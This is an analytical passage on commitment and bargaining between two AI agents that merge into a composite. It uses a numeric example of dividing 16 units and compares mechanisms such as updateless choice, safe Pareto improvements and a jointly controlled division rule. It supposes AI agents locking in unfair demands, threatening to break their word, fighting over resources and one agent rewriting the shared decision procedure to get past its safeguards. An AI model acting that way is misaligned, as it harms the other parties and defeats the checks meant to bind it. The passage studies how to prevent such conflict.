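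Two updateless agents may also start from different beliefs and commit to incompatible policies. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, this leaves them in a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. To avoid being exploited, each agent ignores the other's demand, so each is tempted to demand more if it expects the other to give way. Members of one agent may have an advantage because they share a history and perhaps most of their beliefs.

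### Two demands for 60 percent

Any device that can bind a member to a fair settlement can also bind it to an unfair demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

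A and B each demand 60% of the 16 units, which is 9.6 each, or 19.2 in total. If they lock in these demands before the vote, they can't agree on a division and stay at 5 units each. If they lock them in after the expansion, they may fight. In the earlier example, a fight wasted 8 of the 16 units and left A with 6 and B with 2.

A common suggestion is for each member to commit to a fair demand and punish unfair ones. This works if the other member adjusts its demand in response. But a member that won't adjust its own policy for fear of being exploited should expect that the other might refuse for the same reason.

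The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, they could make the same demands as before, but agree to simulate a fight if talks fail and honour the result. If A wins three quarters of the stock in the simulation, A gets 12 units and B gets 4, and both do better than they would in a real fight. But B started with 5 units, so it would veto the expansion if it foresaw this outcome.

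Even then, the members might not adopt the remedy. B may worry that A will demand more once fighting does less damage. A could promise to make the same demands it would have made if B had refused to take part, but B would have to verify what A would have done in a situation that never arose. A and B might also insist on different versions of the remedy, which would recreate the original dispute.

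Zhu and colleagues' procedure avoids the clash more simply, because no proposal binds anyone until every agent has accepted the whole plan. A and B could adopt the same rule for any commitment they make through the composite. The rule wouldn't stop a member from privately binding itself by rewriting its own goals, so B would still need to inspect A for such changes.

### Once A is three times as strong

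The table compares how far each mechanism could meet the four requirements.

| Mechanism | Inspection | Joint control | Durability | Free revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division rule in the decision procedure | Easy if the rule counts units | Yes, if any change needs both members | Survives growth if A can't override it | Yes, if 8 each stays in force until both agree |
| Jointly built successor | Only if B can read its program | Yes, during construction | Depends on how it changes itself later | Only if the members build in a way to do it |
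| Self-trust | B sees only A's past conduct | No, A decides | Fails if A expects to stay ahead | No, A can threaten to break its word |
| Updateless choice | B must predict A's policy | No, A applies its own policy | Survives growth, but so do mistaken beliefs | Difficult, because the policy ignores later reasons |

Suppose A can now win any fight over resources by 3 to 1. Self-trust will probably fail, since A has little reason to expect to need B's good faith later. An updateless A would keep its word, but B has to be confident before the vote that A is updateless. A jointly built successor would make the settlement binding if B could read it, and it would probably be the safest choice for members with simple, explicit goals. For members that are hard to read, a division rule that neither can change alone seems to be the most promising mechanism.

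How well that rule holds depends on where A's strength comes from. If A has only become better at using resources, the rule can keep crediting 8 units to each member. If A has also become better at rewriting the composite's decision procedure, the rule is only as secure as the safeguards that prevent A from doing so.

That protection doesn't have to be perfect, but the members have to give up some of their gains for it. Suppose they use 2 of the 16 units to build a lock for the rule. They then have 14 units to share, or 7 each. A could take 10.5 by breaking the lock, so the lock holds if A would have to use more than 3.5 units to break it. They should finish the lock before the vote, while A still needs B's consent and is no better than B at getting around it.

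A lock strong enough for one expansion may be too weak for the next. If the composite later had 64 units to share, A would gain 16 units by breaking the rule, instead of 3.5. The members would therefore have to strengthen the lock before each large expansion, and B could withhold its vote until they did.
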